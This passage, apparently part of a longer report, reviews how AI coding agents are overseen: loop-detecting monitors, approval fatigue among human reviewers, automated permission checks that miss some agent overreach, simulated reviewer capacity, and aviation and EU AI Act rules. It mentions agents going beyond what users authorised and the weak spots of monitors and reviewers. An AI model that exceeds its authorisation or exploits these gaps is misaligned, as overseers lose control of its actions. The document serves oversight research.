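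Existing systems mostly use simple rules. *The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026) reports that the agent framework LangGraph stops at 25 rounds by default, while OpenHands looks for five patterns that suggest an agent is stuck. Khan and Khan tested a more flexible "companion" that watches the agent and adds advice to its context when it seems to be looping, drifting or stuck.

In one version of the monitor, the language model that runs the agent also checks, at every second step, whether the agent is on track by reading the agent's three latest steps. The other version applies a small classifier to the model's internal activity, which added no measurable running time.

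In a test with six tasks and three runs of each, the first version had almost no average effect on repetition (d = 0.01) or on the quality of the reasoning (d = 0.05). Repetition here means the share of words that consecutive steps have in common. The same version reduced repetition by 52% to 62%, while taking about 11% of the running time, in two sessions on a single problem, the liar paradox ("this sentence is false").

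The classifier did better in the larger test, with an average effect on quality of d = 0.47, but this ranged from −0.82 to +2.04 across the six tasks. The classifier had also learned from the first version's judgments, which included only three examples of an agent in trouble.

Khan and Khan conclude that companions help on tasks prone to loops and can worsen performance on structured ones. Their results for the first version don't support this. The effects on the two loop-prone tasks were +0.71 and −0.82, and those on the two structured tasks were −0.82 and +0.77. Both pairs average close to zero, but the paper's summary gives +0.37 and −0.29.

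The agent sometimes scored as well as usual, or better, when the companion never intervened, so chance could account for many of the differences. The model also graded its own work, and several entries in the paper's reference list have placeholders where identifying numbers should be. Khan and Khan call the work a feasibility study, and it is not a sound basis for choosing a monitor.

Even a good loop detector would miss mistakes that look like normal work. In Zhu and colleagues' memory tests, most of the wrong replies agents gave after forgetting a fact still looked complete. Mittal recommends testing individual steps wherever that is easy to do, because a system that monitors only final success detects a failure too late to prevent it.

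Stakes can also trigger a check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Microsoft's argument that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. In Amazon's Bedrock Agents, the person can confirm a proposed action or take over to change its details. If an action is irreversible, only a check beforehand helps, and such a check works the same way however long the agent has been running.

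But someone must decide which actions are risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model label 125 actions by coding agents, playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. Many of the actions were chosen to be hard to judge. The reviewers' agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 of the actions safe and the cautious one 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less, but a team would need to settle such differences before relying on a trigger.

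### How carefully people review requests

All these schedules depend on the person checking. Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. To measure carelessness, Anthropic paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each session, a plainly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request, and only 13.6% of the testers blocked it.

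Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This resembles fatigue, but the drop equals a d of about 0.75, more than twice the effect of 30 to 40 minutes of hard tasks in laboratory studies. Habit may explain it better, since a reviewer who has seen 50 harmless requests in a row has good reason to expect another. Unless the command's position was random, the testers who had answered 50 requests may also have been those who clicked fastest. A study could separate these explanations by randomising the position and giving some testers a break just before the command.

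The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it wanted to replace manual approval with an automated check. That check blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not change with session length. Still, testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, so shorter shifts alone would not make this kind of review reliable.

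Automated checks miss problems too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic warns that the system does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Under the interval formula, though, a check that takes almost no effort should run almost continuously. A person can then concentrate on fewer decisions. Claude Code, for example, returns to manual approval after the automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

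People seem to look harder at some requests than at others. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of individual requests. Plans may need changing more often, but they also show what the agent intends to do, whereas a single command can be hard to interpret. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains.

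That paper examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests per session. The paper describes this as decision fatigue. But someone who turns off requests before starting work isn't tired from answering them, and may have decided they aren't worth the time.

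Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. The practitioners' scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. The researchers advise software designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue.

Writing rules in advance would spare people many of these decisions but may not protect them better. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared such rules with approving each action and automated review, among people without professional software backgrounds. Salerno and colleagues describe what appears to be the same experiment, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants' own rules blocked less overreach than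 either alternative, and people had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

### Whether more checks can make review worse

Turan simulated reviewers who tire as requests pile up. A simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of requests, called the reviewer's capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, it gets there at the 65th request.

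With that capacity, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, because the reviewer was fresher when a dangerous one arrived. With a capacity of 50, the best share to send was 72%.

Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue, not from observing people. Anthropic's testers also started far below 100% and ended below Turan's minimum of 20%. If reviewers are that unreliable from the start, improving each review matters more than finding the ideal number of reviews.

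The simulation raises a problem for the interval formula. The formula calls for more checks when each check catches fewer mistakes, but if frequent checks make reviewers careless, following it would make them even more careless.

Experiments suggest that a machine's track record affects how closely people watch it. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people operate a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored its engines. People missed far more of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. They did much better when watching the system was their only job. The results for Pütz and colleagues' gauge watchers and the English mammogram readers suggest that time on the task has a less consistent effect.

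### Working-time rules for pilots and baggage screeners

American rules let a two-pilot airline crew fly for up to eight or nine hours, depending on when it reports for work. Its duty period can last up to 14 hours if it reports in the morning, but only nine if it reports just after midnight. Before each duty period, pilots must have ten hours off, including the chance to get eight hours of uninterrupted sleep.

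Because the limits depend on the time of day, they mainly address sleepiness, for which there is strong evidence. Accident records also support some limit on duty. Jeffrey Goode reported in 2003 that 20% of accidents involving human factors happened to pilots who had been on duty for ten or more hours, but only 10% of duty time was that late in a shift. Like the studies of doctors' afternoon appointments, this comparison cannot fully separate long hours from other differences, such as the time of day.

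European Union rules for airport X-ray screeners address attention over much shorter periods. A screener may review a continuous flow of images for no more than 20 minutes and must then stop for at least ten. The rationale comes from laboratory research on vigilance, but tests of screening itself have had mixed results. In 2016 Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez reported that detection at an airport declined before the 20 minutes were up when bags arrived quickly. In 2020 Daniela Buser, Yanik Sterchi and Adrian Schwaninger had people screen images for an hour and found no such decline, though people who worked without breaks reported more distress.

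Someone who approves a stream of agents' requests has a job much like the screener's. Dangerous requests are rare, most of the others look alike, and a miss may go unnoticed. A similar limit might help, but its exact length would be a guess until someone tests it on this work. Someone who checks an agent's progress every two hours has a different job, where the main concern is ordinary tiredness at the end of a long day or night. None of these rules gives a reason to limit the agent's own hours, because an agent doesn't need sleep.

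### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, degree of autonomy and setting.

The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

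Article 14 doesn't limit how long a person may oversee a system, or set a minimum break or an interval between checks. It does require that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A company could cite a maximum shift as part of that support, but the Act doesn't require one.

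### Fixed intervals, for and against

A rule such as "review the work every two hours" is easy to follow, and an auditor can check compliance from the records. Regular reviews will also catch some mistakes that trigger no alert, such as a forgotten instruction about date formats. Nobody needs to know how fast the agent is getting worse, because a slightly wrong interval does little harm.

The weaknesses of fixed intervals have little to do with drift. An agent can do irreversible damage a minute after a review. Most reviews will also find no new mistakes, about ten in 11 in the example with one mistake every 20 hours and a check every 1.8 hours, and reviewers may get used to approving the work. An auditor who sees that a review took place can't tell whether the reviewer read anything.

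Checks timed around fatigue could also come too late, because a supervisor who assumes that a fresh agent is reliable may save their attention for the later hours. In Wang and colleagues' study, the mistakes that ruined runs usually came early, and in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, checks saved the most time on early mistakes.

A sensible arrangement would have a person review the plan before the agent starts and approve irreversible actions beforehand, at any stage of the task. Automated tests would run throughout, and repeated failures would bring in a person. Reviews at fixed intervals would cover what these checks miss, with the intervals counted in actions if the agent's pace varies a lot. If the agent got stuck or its history contained many failed attempts, someone would check its notes before supervisors reset it.

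The reviewers need monitoring as well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes moving them between tasks and tracking whether they disagree with the agent less often over time. Falling disagreement could mean that the reviewers have become less careful or that the agent has improved. Occasionally planting a harmless error would help show which, much as airports project fake weapons onto images of real bags. If reviewers caught fewer planted errors late in a shift, the organisation would have reason to shorten it.
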